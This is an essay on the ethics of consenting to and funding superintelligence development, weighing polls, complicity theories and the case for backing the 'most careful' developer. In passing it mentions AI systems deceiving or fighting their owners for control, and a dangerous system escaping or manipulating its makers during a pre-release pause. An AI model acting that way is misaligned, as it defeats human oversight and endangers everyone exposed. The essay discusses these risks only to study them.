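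Informing voters fairly would also be hard, because their answers depend on who informs them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of the risk among 89 attendees at a Harvard event rose from about 50% to about 70%. The event was about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Nate Soares co-wrote both the book and the survey report. The same audience might have lowered its estimates after a day at an AI developer's office.

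Knowing more about AI doesn't lead everyone to the same view. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults, 79% of the people who knew most about what current AI can do called possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who knew least. But 52% of respondents who worked in AI supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, more than in any other group.

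Ordinary elections are a poor substitute for consent, because voters choose candidates for many reasons at once. A candidate who wins on the cost of living has not obtained anyone's consent to superintelligence. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 US registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

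*Earned Consent* (Pacaol and Tumulak, 2026) argues that the need for consent to solar geoengineering can be overridden. An AI developer might likewise argue that 170,000 deaths a day are an emergency that overrides the need for consent. It would then be giving up its claim to have consent, and would have to show that the benefits justify endangering people who refused.

### Choosing for an 80-year-old and a child

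A developer who uses Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with risky surgery to justify going ahead is appealing to hypothetical consent. Doctors sometimes operate without asking when a patient is unconscious and would die if the doctors waited, but most of the people whom superintelligence would endanger are conscious, and a developer could ask them. Wong also cites the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who doubted that an agreement people never made can bind them. If the gamble is acceptable because it is good for people, saying they would have agreed to it does not justify it further.

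A patient also weighs only his own prospects, while a developer chooses for people whose prospects differ widely. The table applies the formulas from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to three people. It assumes that success would give each of them 1,400 more years of life, that the risk of catastrophe starts at 50%, that safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and that each person's yearly chance of dying is one divided by the years they have left.

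| Person | Years left | Limit if the choice is now or never | Risk at which to launch if waiting is possible | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80-year-old | 10 | 99.3% | 48% | 4 months |
| Average person | 40 | 97.1% | 19% | 9 years |
| Child | 80 | 94.3% | 10% | 15 years |

All three should accept almost any risk if the choice is now or never, but their interests conflict if they can wait. Launching on the best date for the old man would expose the child to a 48% risk of death, although she would do best to wait until the risk fell to 10%. If the launch waited until then, he would have about a 22% chance of living to see it. A real child should want to wait even longer, because her chance of dying in any one of the next 15 years is far below one in 80.

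People also differ in what they want from a longer life. Bostrom considers and rejects the view that dying before about 70 is bad but living much longer adds little. Someone who holds that view can still refuse his bargain. If a girl cares only about reaching 70, and her chance of doing so is 80% without superintelligence and 96% with it if no catastrophe occurs, the highest probability of catastrophe she would accept is 17% instead of 94%.

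Guesses about what other people would accept are often wrong. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions on their behalf systematically underestimated how reluctant they were to give up time. Bostrom uses the study to show that old people value more life, but it also suggests that developers could misjudge what billions of strangers would accept. Häggström considers it a kind of paternalism to argue that people are confused about their own interests and would agree if they thought clearly, and he does not favor such paternalism when it involves a large risk of killing everyone.

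### What people say when asked

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". When the Center for AI Safety wrote about the statement, more than 50,000 people had signed it, including five Nobel laureates and well-known figures from the left and the right. Requiring public buy-in amounts to requiring collective consent, but the statement doesn't specify how large a majority is needed or in which countries.

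The institute also published Bryson Gillette's survey, conducted from September 29 to October 5, 2025. Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI as far better than the best people at virtually all mental tasks. The description mentioned both enormous benefits and extreme risks, although the institute campaigns for restrictions. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a later poll of US likely voters, recruited through online panels on June 10 and 11, 2026. The closest evidence on acceptable risk is an Australian survey described in *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (University of Queensland, 2026).

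| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 US adults | How to develop superhuman AI | 30% never, and another 34% only once it is safe and controllable |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 US likely voters | Whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show control | 82% yes, 8% no |
| AI Policy Institute | The same | A ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
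| AI Policy Institute | The same | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| University of Queensland | 933 Australians | Whether AI should be at least as safe as commercial aviation | 94% yes |

These answers are good evidence that most Americans do not consent to superintelligence on present terms. They are weaker evidence that most want to prohibit it, because support for a ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards instead of no regulation. The AI Policy Institute found a similar effect with local data centers, where support for a ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative came with safety rules. Hansson's point about finished proposals therefore matters in practice, since whoever chooses the options can change which one gets a majority. The 82% may also be somewhat inflated, since people tend to agree when asked agree-or-disagree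 questions.

None of these pollsters asked what probability of extinction people would accept. If respondents meant it literally, the Australian result implies that the acceptable probability is very low. A commercial flight carries about a one-in-30-million risk of death, and an equal risk of extinction would mean about 270 expected deaths. The University of Queensland puts expert estimates of AI risk at least 4,000 times higher, or about one in 7,500. Even that is far below most published probabilities of catastrophe. But few respondents can have known how safe flying is, and passengers choose to fly, unlike people exposed to AI risk. Noetel (2026) adds that nine in ten respondents said safeguards such as mandatory testing and independent audits would increase their trust, so many might accept more AI if a regulator supervised it.

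Older people are the most worried about AI, although Bostrom's calculation gives them the strongest reason to hurry its development. Among US voters aged 65 and over, 73% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. The older voters may have been thinking of fraud or lost jobs rather than extinction. Bostrom also notes that people may disagree about how risky AI is, care about a grandchild or misjudge their own interests. Even so, a developer can't claim to be taking the gamble on behalf of older people when so many of them seem not to want it.

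Promising longer lives might not persuade the people exposed to accept the risk. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts, but only 58% called ending disease, aging and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI.

### Whether benefits can stand in for consent

A company that floods a farmer's field can pay him afterward, but an AI developer would have to compensate people for the risk of extinction in advance, because afterward nobody would be left to pay or be paid. If each life is valued at $1 million, a tenth of Jones's American figure, a 1% risk of death would require paying each person $10,000. Paying everyone would cost $80 trillion, about two-thirds of what the world produces in a year. At a risk of 0.01%, the payment would be $100 each, or $800 billion, roughly half of what Anthropic was worth at its offering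 price.

Even if people were paid in full for the risk, they would not have consented to it. The farmer can refuse to sell his field at any price, and a person who receives $100 she never asked for has not agreed to anything. Payment makes the arrangement fairer, which matters to people who think a fair system can override the right not to be exposed to risk. Future wealth from superintelligence does less to make it fairer, since people would receive that wealth only if they survived.

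The economist Robin Hanson has suggested making developers pay for near misses. A developer would owe (M + H) × F^N, where H is the harm an AI has done, M and F are numbers set by lawmakers, and N is how many of eight warning signs contributed, such as deliberate deception or fighting its owners for control. If H is $900 million, M is $100 million, F is 2 and N is 5, the developer owes $32 billion. This would give developers a strong reason to avoid small disasters that resemble the start of a large one. It would not help if no smaller disaster came before the catastrophe, and a developer that could not afford the damages would need insurance, which may not exist on that scale.

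### Shares for everyone

Bostrom has proposed spreading the benefits through open global investment, in which people and governments anywhere could buy shares in the companies building the most advanced AI, and each company would be regulated by the government of the country where it was based. Anthropic's listing, for example, lets anyone with the money and a brokerage account own part of the company. But an equal share for each of the world's 8 billion people would have cost about $190 at the offering price, which is a lot for a family living on a few dollars a day. Owning shares would not give them control of the company either, because the founders have kept it.

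Buying a share in an AI developer doesn't mean consenting to the risk. A translator who expects AI to take her job might buy Anthropic stock to protect her income while wishing nobody would build superintelligence. Her purchase could also help fund its development. A participant in an online discussion of Bostrom's proposal suggested that governments buy only existing shares and avoid public offerings, so that their money wouldn't speed up AI development.

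Wei Dai objects that the plan would legitimize giving founders and early investors extra influence over the future, or at least enormous profits. He thinks these people have made the world worse by raising the risk of extinction, so he finds the reward hard to accept for reasons of both fairness and incentives. By the public offering, Tallinn's stake had grown about 260-fold, and the average founder's stake was worth about $20 billion, as much as the equal shares of more than 100 million people combined.

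A defender of the proposal replied that capitalism seldom ties rewards to a person's effect on extinction risk, and that governments should be reluctant to confiscate the gains of people who followed the rules. Governments could still tax the largest fortunes, perhaps by an extra 10% on gains above $1 trillion. At that threshold, Anthropic's value would have to rise about fiftyfold before the average founder owed the extra tax. A much lower threshold would partly answer Dai's fairness objection, but it would do less about incentives, because founders who expected to keep most of a vast fortune would still have reason to expose everyone to the risk and share the proceeds afterward.

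### What a funder could require

A funder who thinks that superintelligence needs the world's consent can make her funding conditional on that consent. A lender might require immediate repayment if the developer starts training, without public approval, a system more capable than an agreed level. An early investor who pays in stages could withhold the last payment until the public approves.

A funder would have to define approval before paying. Until governments representing most of the world's people can agree, she might accept the decision of randomly chosen citizens from many countries who had heard from both developers and critics. These citizens should be able to choose a slower plan as well as accept or reject the developer's. She could also require a majority in every region and age group, so that the old could not impose the risk on the young, or the rich on the poor. That requirement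 would still override some people's refusals, but it would be much harder to meet than a single overall majority.

The funder should ask the people exposed to vote twice, once before training begins and again before release. People would be best informed during the pause that Bostrom suggests between building a full system and releasing it, but a dangerous system could escape or manipulate its makers during that pause.

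She can also ask the developer to publish its estimate of the probability of catastrophe, with its reasons, since people can't give informed consent to a risk the developer doesn't disclose. She should also ask what the developer will do if people say no, because the consultation is only publicity if it intends to go ahead anyway.

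## Whether a funder shares in a developer's wrong

If a developer wrongs people by risking their lives without their consent, a funder who pays for its work could be complicit even though she trains no models herself. Being complicit means sharing responsibility for someone else's wrong because you contributed to it. Philosophers disagree about what makes a person complicit. Some think it is enough to help knowingly, others think she must take part in a shared project, and still others think the fault lies in what her support expresses.

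### Helping someone else do wrong

Lepora and Goodin (2013) develop the causal account in *On Complicity and Compromise*. On their account, a person is complicit if she voluntarily does something that contributes to another's wrong, and if she believes, or should reasonably believe, that he is doing wrong and that she is helping. She need not share his purposes or join him in what he does. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, gives the example of a shop assistant who is complicit if he sells a knife to a customer obviously planning a stabbing spree, even if the assistant hates the plan.

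According to Lepora and Goodin, how much blame an accomplice deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible she is for her part in it, how much she contributed, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Katz explains that they multiply the badness of the wrong by the size of the contribution.

A buyer in Anthropic's public offering can say that another bidder would have taken her shares. That greatly reduces her effect on the risk, but on Katz's argument she could still be complicit. If 10,000 strangers each throw a rock at a man, all the rocks hit him at once, and any ten would have killed him, then no single throw makes a difference. Katz still thinks each thrower helped to kill him and acted wrongly. Similarly, if a motion needs three votes and gets four, each of the four voters helped to pass it. By the same reasoning, a buyer whose $10 million reached Anthropic helped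 to pay for its work, even if another bidder would have bought the shares.

The unreplaced share therefore can't be the only measure of how much a funder contributes. A simple alternative is her share of all the money raised. Anthropic has raised at least $246 billion, so a funder who provided $10 million supplied about one part in 25,000. If the company's work adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction, that amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and dividing them among its funders by amount gives her about 3,200. This figure doesn't depend on how much of her money others would have replaced. It is too high, though, because employees and suppliers also contributed.

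Katz is unsure that a very small contribution is usually wrong all things considered. He imagines Carla, who finds a beautiful dress in a large chain store and learns that slaves made it. If a fair-trade dress costs the same, she should buy that one. If it costs three times as much and her family is short of money, buying the slave-made dress may be permissible. The case is hard if she can afford the better dress but would have less to spend on her own pleasures. An investor who can earn almost the same return elsewhere is like Carla when both dresses cost the same, so even a slight contribution is enough reason to invest elsewhere.

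A person who buys existing shares is harder to classify, because her money goes to another shareholder. Katz compares Carla with someone who takes a discarded dress from the dumpster behind the store, which gives the company nothing. The share buyer does slightly more for the company, because her purchase helps support the share price.

Some funders are more than accomplices. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* explains that the lookout and the getaway driver in a bank robbery are co-principals, who commit the crime together with the people holding the guns. So are consultants who customize and install a database that an oppressive regime uses to track innocent people. A founding investor who helps choose a developer's strategy, recruits its first researchers and joins its board is in much the same position, so if the developer's plan is wrong, the wrong is partly hers.

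### Taking part in a shared project

The philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks that members of a group are accountable for what the group does "independently of the actual difference [they] make". *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* illustrates this with the Allied bombing of Dresden. An airman could truthfully say that the city would have burned just as badly without him, but he still has a moral connection to the firestorm that someone at home in Iowa does not.

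As Katz describes the theory, people act jointly when they have overlapping ideas of a common goal and each does something meant to contribute to it. They do not have to want the goal. An airman who opposes the raid but flies to avoid a dishonorable discharge still takes part. So does a founding investor who dreads superintelligence but backs a developer in the hope of making it more careful, because she intends the company to succeed at building powerful AI.

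It is less clear whether a buyer in a public offering participates. Katz argues that Carla doesn't join the store's project, because she wants a dress and has no interest in organizing its supply chain. A shareholder is closer to the company than a customer is, because she profits only if it does well, but that alone doesn't make her a participant. Someone who bets on a horse also profits only if it wins, and she does nothing to help it run. A buyer who subscribes to new shares because she wants Anthropic to lead the industry participates in Kutz's sense, while one who expects to sell them within a week probably doesn't. A lender would be just as happy if the company never built superintelligence and repaid her from chatbot subscriptions. A saver in an index fund may not know that she owns the shares.

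In *Complicity, Conspiracy, and Shareholder Liability*, Kutz (2000) applies his theory to shareholders' liability for harm their companies do. In *Does Control Make a Difference?*, Crowe (2024) also rejects the idea that shareholders can never be liable. He concludes that moral arguments support holding at least some shareholders personally liable, but do not support unlimited liability for every shareholder in proportion to their holdings. An investor with a board seat and a saver with $1,500 in an index fund should not be held responsible for a developer's conduct on the same terms.

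Critics think Kutz is wrong to drop causation. *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* objects that without it nobody can say which acts belong to a harm. Katz considers a Nazi whose online posts win no converts because even other Nazis ignore him, and calls this attempted complicity. That would also describe a fund that bid for Anthropic's shares to help the company but received none, as happened to more than half of the institutions that applied.

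### What the money expresses

A funder may also do wrong by endorsing a developer. Katz cites the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who suggests that people call for divestment, even when it will achieve little, because owning the shares makes them part of a wicked system. Katz himself focuses on the victims. A shop assistant who sold the knife used against a victim could tell her that he had cared about her all along, but he sold it anyway, which suggests that he didn't care enough.

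On this account, who the funder is and what she says both matter, as Wei Dai recognized when he refused to lend Anthropic his name. But Katz thinks that someone whose contribution is tiny shows a disrespect closer to giving offense than to a clear moral wrong. Endorsement alone is therefore a weak reason to condemn an ordinary shareholder, though it strengthens the case against a famous one.

A funder can restrict what its money pays for and still endorse the recipient. Katz imagines an agency that gives money reserved for the arts to a government that is carrying out ethnic cleansing elsewhere in the country. He thinks the agency is complicit, perhaps because its gift makes the government look more legitimate. A donor who pays only for a developer's safety research could likewise make the developer look more legitimate, and could free its other money for larger models. But she has a better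 defense than the agency, because safety research may reduce the harm that makes the developer's work wrong, while arts funding does nothing to stop ethnic cleansing.

The table applies the three accounts to typical cases.

| Funder | Knowing contribution | Shared project | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding investor | Large, and essential if nobody else would have paid | Yes, even if she has doubts | Strong, especially if she is well known |
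| Buyer in a public offering | Small, but her money reaches the developer | Only if she buys to help the company succeed | Weak, unless she promotes the shares |
| Lender | Depends on the size and purpose of the loan | Usually not | Weak |
| Index-fund saver | Close to none | No | Almost none, unless she knows and could cheaply leave |

The accounts disagree most about lenders. A bank that lends $10 billion for a data center to train the next model contributes far more than an early investor who put in $100,000, so on the causal account it may deserve more blame. On Kutz's account, the early investor is a participant but the bank may not be. The causal account is more convincing here, because the bank knows exactly what its loan is for, and being indifferent to the result does not count in its favor.

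### Alexander's test for forbidden support

Someone can be complicit and still do the right thing. Lepora and Goodin think that contributing to a wrong is itself wrong, but might still be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. A funder therefore also needs to know whether some rule forbids her from supporting a developer even for a good cause.

The blogger Scott Alexander looks for such a rule in *What Deontological Bars?* A "deontological bar" is a side constraint. He describes a dispute among people who worry about AI. Some want to help the least irresponsible developers win the race, while others want to pause or ban AI research, and each side suspects the other of breaking a bar. In his example, one company is 90% likely to destroy the world with its product, while a rival's product is 80% likely to take over. Giving money to the rival "seems kind of like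 endorsing evil". He compares this with a poll that asked people whether they would become concentration camp guards if they expected to be only 90% as brutal as the average guard. The prisoners would suffer less, but many people feel that nobody should take the job.

Alexander starts from the rule against assassinating elected leaders. An assassin who expects to save thousands of lives is probably wrong about the consequences. Even one who is right should hold back, because far more people believe they can foresee such things than actually can, and the only stable arrangement is one in which nobody tries. He then tests some general rules that might explain this:

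1. Act only in ways that would be good if everyone acted that way. This forbids assassination, but it also tells Ukraine to abolish its army, since a world without armies would be better.
2. Don't be the first to break a norm that generally works. Ukraine may now keep its army, because other countries have armies too. But Alexander could also exaggerate a charity's merits on his blog, since no working norm prevents mild misinformation online, and he thinks he still shouldn't.
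3. Don't do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down in such a way that you would be cooperating while your enemy defects. This permits Ukraine's army. It still forbids the exaggeration, because other bloggers' misinformation is not directed at Alexander and doesn't doom him to lose.

Applying his rule to AI, he considers the norm against supporting AI companies thoroughly broken, because many already exist, with tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. He also sees no other group that is refraining from funding the least responsible companies and would be betrayed if worried people funded the most responsible ones. He concludes that neither supporters nor people who campaign for a pause through mass politics violate any prohibition. But he notes that the same reasoning would let someone take the job of the slightly less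 brutal guard. He thinks a person who refuses that job must act as if everyone would follow her rule, even though she knows they won't, and that this makes it hard to explain why Ukraine may keep its army.

Alexander's verdict follows from his second rule, which he had already rejected because of the blog. His third and final rule makes an exception, but the exception requires more than a broken norm. A would-be guard who refuses the job is not left at the mercy of an enemy who accepted one. The exception therefore doesn't cover him, and the rule forbids him to take the job, so Alexander did not need to worry that it excuses him.

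But the third rule is also stricter with funders than he suggests. A woman who declines to buy AI shares is mostly in the blogger's position, since other investors' purchases are not an attack on her. She could claim Ukraine's exception because a careless developer's superintelligence might kill her, which is an important difference between her and the guard, who is in no danger from the camp. But Ukraine's army protects Ukrainians, while the product she would be paying for has, in Alexander's own example, an 80% chance of disaster for everyone, including her. Her claim to the exception therefore depends on whether supporting this company makes people safer.

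The guard is also a poor model for most funders, because he would beat prisoners himself. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, argues that a person can be complicit because her professional role depends on the principles of the institution she works in. A camp guard's role exists only because the camp exists to imprison and kill, and being gentler doesn't change what the job is for. Some of a developer's engineers and directors are in a comparable position if its work is wrong. An outside investor is more like a bank choosing which of two camps to lend to. Most people would condemn that bank even if it chose the less brutal camp, so the investor can't defend herself only by pointing out that she works outside the developer. A better defense is that a camp is meant to harm its prisoners, while a developer hopes that nobody will die.

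### Whether sincere optimism excuses a funder

Alexander's example assumes that the supporter expects a disaster, but many funders don't. *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply to his essay, argues that supporting an AI company can break a bar only if the supporter believes that the company has a relatively high chance of causing great harm. It isn't enough that the chance really is high. Similarly, a guest who smashes a glass on purpose breaks his host's rule against destroying things, but a guest who drops one by accident doesn't. The supporter must believe the facts that make her act wrong, but she doesn't have to believe that it is wrong. According to the reply, critics who think a supporter underestimates the danger should tell her so rather than accuse her of breaking a rule that binds only people who share their beliefs.

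On this view, an investor who agrees with Hinton that extinction is 50% likely may violate a prohibition by buying shares, while one who agrees with LeCun that the risk is far lower would not violate it by buying the same shares on the same day. This is a sensible way to assign blame, and it explains why the argument has the most force against investors who are already worried.

One commenter objected that moral rules exist to coordinate people who disagree, so a rule must sometimes bind people who think it gives the wrong answer. The author replied that a single rule can refer to beliefs, as the rule against lying does when it forbids people to say what they believe is false. Optimists and pessimists can therefore follow the same rule, but that doesn't make the rule effective. The people keenest to invest in AI tend to be optimists, so a rule that exempts them would leave most of the investment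 unrestricted.

Excusing people who didn't try to find out would be worse still. Someone who passes on a damaging rumor without checking it does wrong even if she hasn't lied. Lepora and Goodin therefore also consider what a person should reasonably have believed. By that standard, Katz's shopper Carla can't plead ignorance, because she can easily look up the store on a boycott website. But if a website deceives her by falsely claiming to sell fair-trade dresses, she isn't complicit unless she learns the truth and keeps buying.

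Buyers in Anthropic's offering are like the Carla who could look it up, because the prospectus warned them of catastrophic risks. Even a buyer who never opened it could have known about them. But the warning gave no probability, and an investor who studied the evidence and honestly concluded that the risk was 0.01% might be mistaken without being at fault. Her other opinions can help show whether her estimate is honest. If she puts the danger from AI at 10% when she argues for regulating OpenAI, but at 0.1% when someone asks about her Anthropic shares, she has probably chosen the lower number to justify her investment. Her careless belief may make her less blameworthy than someone who invests while expecting a disaster, but it does not excuse her.

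### Funding the most careful developer

Worried investors usually defend themselves by saying that others will build superintelligence anyway, and that it is better for the most careful company to build it first. Tallinn reasoned partly this way about Anthropic. Investors who use this defense accept that the company's work is dangerous but consider it the lesser evil.

People argued about this defense at length in 2025, under a post by Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic who told its employees that their work on more capable models did not benefit the world. One participant asked why someone at Anthropic shouldn't build such models if they put the chance of doom at 15% with Anthropic building human-level AI and 30% with another company building it. The participant said that the obvious alternative, persuading governments to make everyone pause, might fail, and that Anthropic might have more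 influence on governments, do better safety research and set an example for its rivals if it stayed at the frontier. Samin replied that anyone who believed this should say so publicly and ask the US government to stop every company, including Anthropic, from building something so dangerous. He added that the comparison also had to include the chance that Anthropic would be first and the chance that other companies would then refrain from building their own systems.

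The last of these makes a large difference. If both companies end up building their systems, humanity has to survive a 15% risk and a 30% risk, for a total of 1 − 0.85 × 0.70, or 40.5%, whichever company goes first. The careful company's lead reduces the risk by the full 15 points only if the first success always prevents the second attempt, and by 7.5 points if it does so half the time. If the careful company exists only because of its early investors, and both companies go on to build, those investors have raised the total risk from 30% to 40.5%.

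The defense also fails if there is a better option. Suppose worried investors, acting together, could either ensure that the careful company won or refuse to fund anyone, which would have some chance of stopping superintelligence altogether. If the risk of catastrophe is 15% when the careful company wins and 30% when another does, refusing is better only if that chance is above 50%. With Alexander's 80% and 90%, refusing is better if the chance is above 11%. The people who think every developer is extremely dangerous therefore have the weakest case for funding the careful one as the lesser evil. One participant in the discussion under Samin's post thought it plausible that the world would gain five to ten years if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped. Both that estimate and the claim that others will build anyway are guesses, and the claim becomes less true as more people refuse.

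The investment also must not make the race more dangerous. Suppose a careful company enters the race with a 40% chance of winning. If nothing else changes, the risk of catastrophe falls from 30% to 24%. But if the extra competition makes every developer hurry, and this raises each one's risk by more than six percentage points, the overall risk is higher than before.

Some critics would reject the defense even if all the numbers supported it. One of them imagined an assassin who plans to kill two people but promises to spare one if you kill the other yourself. Agreeing would save a life, but you would still be a murderer. A defender of Anthropic preferred to judge actions by their consequences when human extinction was at stake, and argued that ordinary morality has exceptions, such as risky surgery on a dying patient. The critic answered that even a surgeon needs consent. That is a good answer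 to a developer that claims to be saving people who have refused its help. But the assassin comparison is also imperfect, because he asks you to kill a particular person for certain, while a careful developer might lower every person's risk of death. People who think the wrong lies in making someone's prospects worse could accept such a developer, but those who think nobody may knowingly impose a serious risk on others without consent could not.

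One participant asked whether people would have rioted against the inventors of nuclear weapons, which also carried some risk of killing everyone. Another replied that the incentives were different. A country whose enemy has a nuclear weapon wants one to avoid destruction, and once both have them, neither wants to use them. But AI developers earn more money by going further than their rivals, so each has a reason to keep increasing the danger. The defender said he disliked nuclear weapons too but wouldn't ask one country to give them up while its enemies kept theirs.

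The analogy with nuclear deterrence is a poor justification for funding a second developer. A bomb deters because its owner controls it and the enemy fears it. The main danger from superintelligence is that its owner loses control, and a rival's system does nothing to prevent that. A careless company will not test its model more thoroughly just because a careful one also has a model. The analogy would work better if a safe superintelligence could defend people against a dangerous one, but the careful company would then have to build a safe system in time, which its critics doubt it can do.

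A funder's defense is also harder to make than a developer's. She can't say both that her money is harmless because others would have supplied it and that it helps the careful company win. If others would have replaced nearly all of it, it does very little harm or good. A buyer in Anthropic's oversubscribed offering is close to this position, so she has to justify the purchase in some other way, such as by what she will do with the profits. A lender can say she is helping the careful company win if the developer needs the loan and she would refuse the same terms to a more careless rival. An index-fund saver can't say this, because her fund buys careful and careless companies alike.

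A funder who meets all these conditions may be right to pay, but if Lepora and Goodin are correct, she has still contributed to a wrong and owes people an explanation. A critic commenting on Samin's post said he would think better of a developer that loudly told the public it might be building a doomsday machine and asked them to shut down its whole industry. Another participant compared this to asking for consent. Amodei's call in September 2026 for the industry to slow down did part of this. An investor can do the same by publicly supporting a law that would stop the company she has invested in, even though the law might make her shares worthless.

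## Whether a moderate credence is enough to forbid funding

People who think a catastrophe is possible but unlikely often want a single number to settle whether funding is permissible. Two such rules are easy to apply but fail in simple cases. Under the first, helping to build superintelligence is wrong only if disaster is nearly certain. Under the second, nobody who sees a real chance of human extinction, even 1%, may help fund its development.

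### A 1% risk for five minutes

The near-certainty rule fails in the case of Häggström's taxi driver, who would wrong the family in the back seat by jumping the drawbridge without asking them, even though the jump would go well 99 times in 100. The jump would save five minutes. A passenger with 40 years to live has about 21 million minutes left, so a 1% risk of death is an expected loss of about 210,000 minutes, or nearly five months.

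A funder can be responsible for a risk that someone else takes. Suppose a man filming stunts from the bank offers the driver $100 to jump, and the driver accepts. The man has paid someone to endanger a family, and the 99% chance that they will be fine doesn't excuse him.

Häggström names three differences between the taxi driver and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, when Altman decides whether to release a new model. Nobody knows the probability that the model will cause a catastrophe, far more is at stake, and Altman, unlike the driver, doesn't ask the people he puts at risk. Häggström thinks all three strengthen Altman's duty of restraint. He seems right about the missing permission, and not knowing the size of a risk is hardly a reason to take it. But the larger stakes can count in the developer's favor, because the possible benefit to each person is larger too. A 1% risk of death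 reduces the average person's life expectancy by about five months, whether it comes from a taxi or an AI. Saving five minutes can't make up for that, but several extra centuries of life might. The taxi case therefore shows that a 1% risk can be enough to make an act wrong, but leaves open whether it is enough when the benefit is enormous.

### Paying for better tires

Now suppose the driver will jump whatever anyone says, and a bystander can pay for new tires that would halve the chance of a crash. A rule against funding anything that carries a 1% risk of death would forbid the bystander from buying them.

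A funder of AI can be in the same position. Suppose a developer has trained a powerful model and can afford only a month of safety tests. The funder thinks that releasing the model carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, and that a $10 million grant for longer tests would lower the risk to 9.9%. The grant would save 8 million lives in expectation. If her 10% credence forbade her to fund the developer, the risk would stay at 10%.

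Someone who favors the strict rule could reply that a grant may encourage a developer to go ahead with a model it would otherwise have shelved, just as new tires may give a nervous driver the courage to jump. If the developer would have had a 5% chance of shelving the model without the grant, the risk would have been only 9.5%, so the grant raised it. In this example, any chance of shelving above 1% would make the grant harmful. The objection is serious, but it is about the grant's effects, and the funder can't answer it by consulting her credence in a catastrophe.

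### Why Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic, which he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, fits neither rule. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, much of it studying whether AI might destroy humanity. He left at the end of October 2025 to help design Claude's character and write the specification of how it should behave.

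He thinks AI has a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing, or playing an important part in, human extinction or disempowerment. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive. He knows of no adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and the most promising plan he has found relies on luck or on getting weaker AIs to solve the problem in time.

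Carlsmith also denies that the medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk. He thinks this is probably true even for someone who cares only about herself, because she would do better to wait at least a few years for a safer system. In Bostrom's model of waiting, delay is also better when the risk starts high and research reduces it quickly.

The one kind of justification left for building superintelligence is that someone else will build it otherwise. Carlsmith warns that people can abuse this argument when they really just want to be involved. Häggström is more hostile to it. He lists it as one explanation for what developers do, but says that this doesn't automatically excuse them. He compares developers who act on it under market pressure to players who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do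 it.

In reply to this comparison, Carlsmith grants that a developer might have reason to act as it wants every developer to act, but only if the others' choices are suitably linked to its own. Some developers seem determined to continue whatever anyone else does, so he doesn't think Anthropic should shut down alone, though he says a time may come when it should. This is a good reason to doubt that one company's withdrawal would end the race, but a weaker reason for that company to build superintelligence, since two dangerous systems can be worse than one.

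His case for joining Anthropic begins with the company's overall effect. Frontier developers can do useful things that outsiders can't, such as studying how the most advanced models misbehave and giving credible warnings to governments, and he considers Anthropic unusually likely to do them. He thinks this good outweighs the harm Anthropic does by intensifying the race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He is also skeptical that Anthropic would do the right thing if it would severely damage its business.

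Carlsmith doesn't think the decision depends on that judgment, however. In a footnote on the ethics of joining a harmful organization, he says that a new employee should by default expect to strengthen whatever the organization is already doing, but that her own work can outweigh this if it pushes in a good direction. A moral rule might still forbid the job, but he does not try to settle that question there. He relies on a "reasonably strong intuition" that some people he knows are right to work on safety at AI companies. He concludes that an organization's harmfulness doesn't by itself show that nobody should work there.

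That conclusion is modest and probably correct. But an intuition about respected colleagues is weak evidence that no moral rule forbids what they do, because people find it hard to think badly of colleagues they admire. He also considered opposing such companies, for instance by lobbying for a treaty, although one critic complained that he had ignored this option. He replied that the world needs safety research as well as restraint, and that people inside companies can help bring restraint about. He chose not to explain how he had compared his alternatives, so readers can't check that part of his decision.

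### From a job to an investment

Carlsmith can say that his job may do good even if Anthropic does harm, because he chose the job for what he would work on. A shareholder can't choose what her money pays for, so his warning that a newcomer strengthens whatever the organization is already doing applies more to her. If a developer spent a tenth of her money on safety and the rest on more capable models, each safety dollar would have to lower the risk nine times as much as each other dollar raised it, just to offset the added risk. Unless she can restrict her money to safety work or has real influence over how the company spends it, the case for investing depends almost entirely on whether the company does more good than harm.

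A mistaken job is also easier to correct than a mistaken investment. Carlsmith says he will leave if he concludes that he was wrong to join, and Anthropic would then lose his future work. An investor who changes her mind can sell her shares, but the company keeps her money. So she needs to be surer before investing than he does before joining. He also joined partly to learn from the inside, and an investor can't expect to learn much that way.

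Carlsmith's argument that others will build superintelligence anyway applies only partly to investors. It may explain why a careful developer should stay in the race, but it doesn't show that the developer needs a particular investor's money. Carlsmith had skills that suited an unusual job, whereas one investor's money is interchangeable with another's.

His worry about appearing to endorse Anthropic does apply to investors. He addressed it by publishing his disagreements with the company, so that people would not read too much approval into his decision. A well-known investor can easily do the same.

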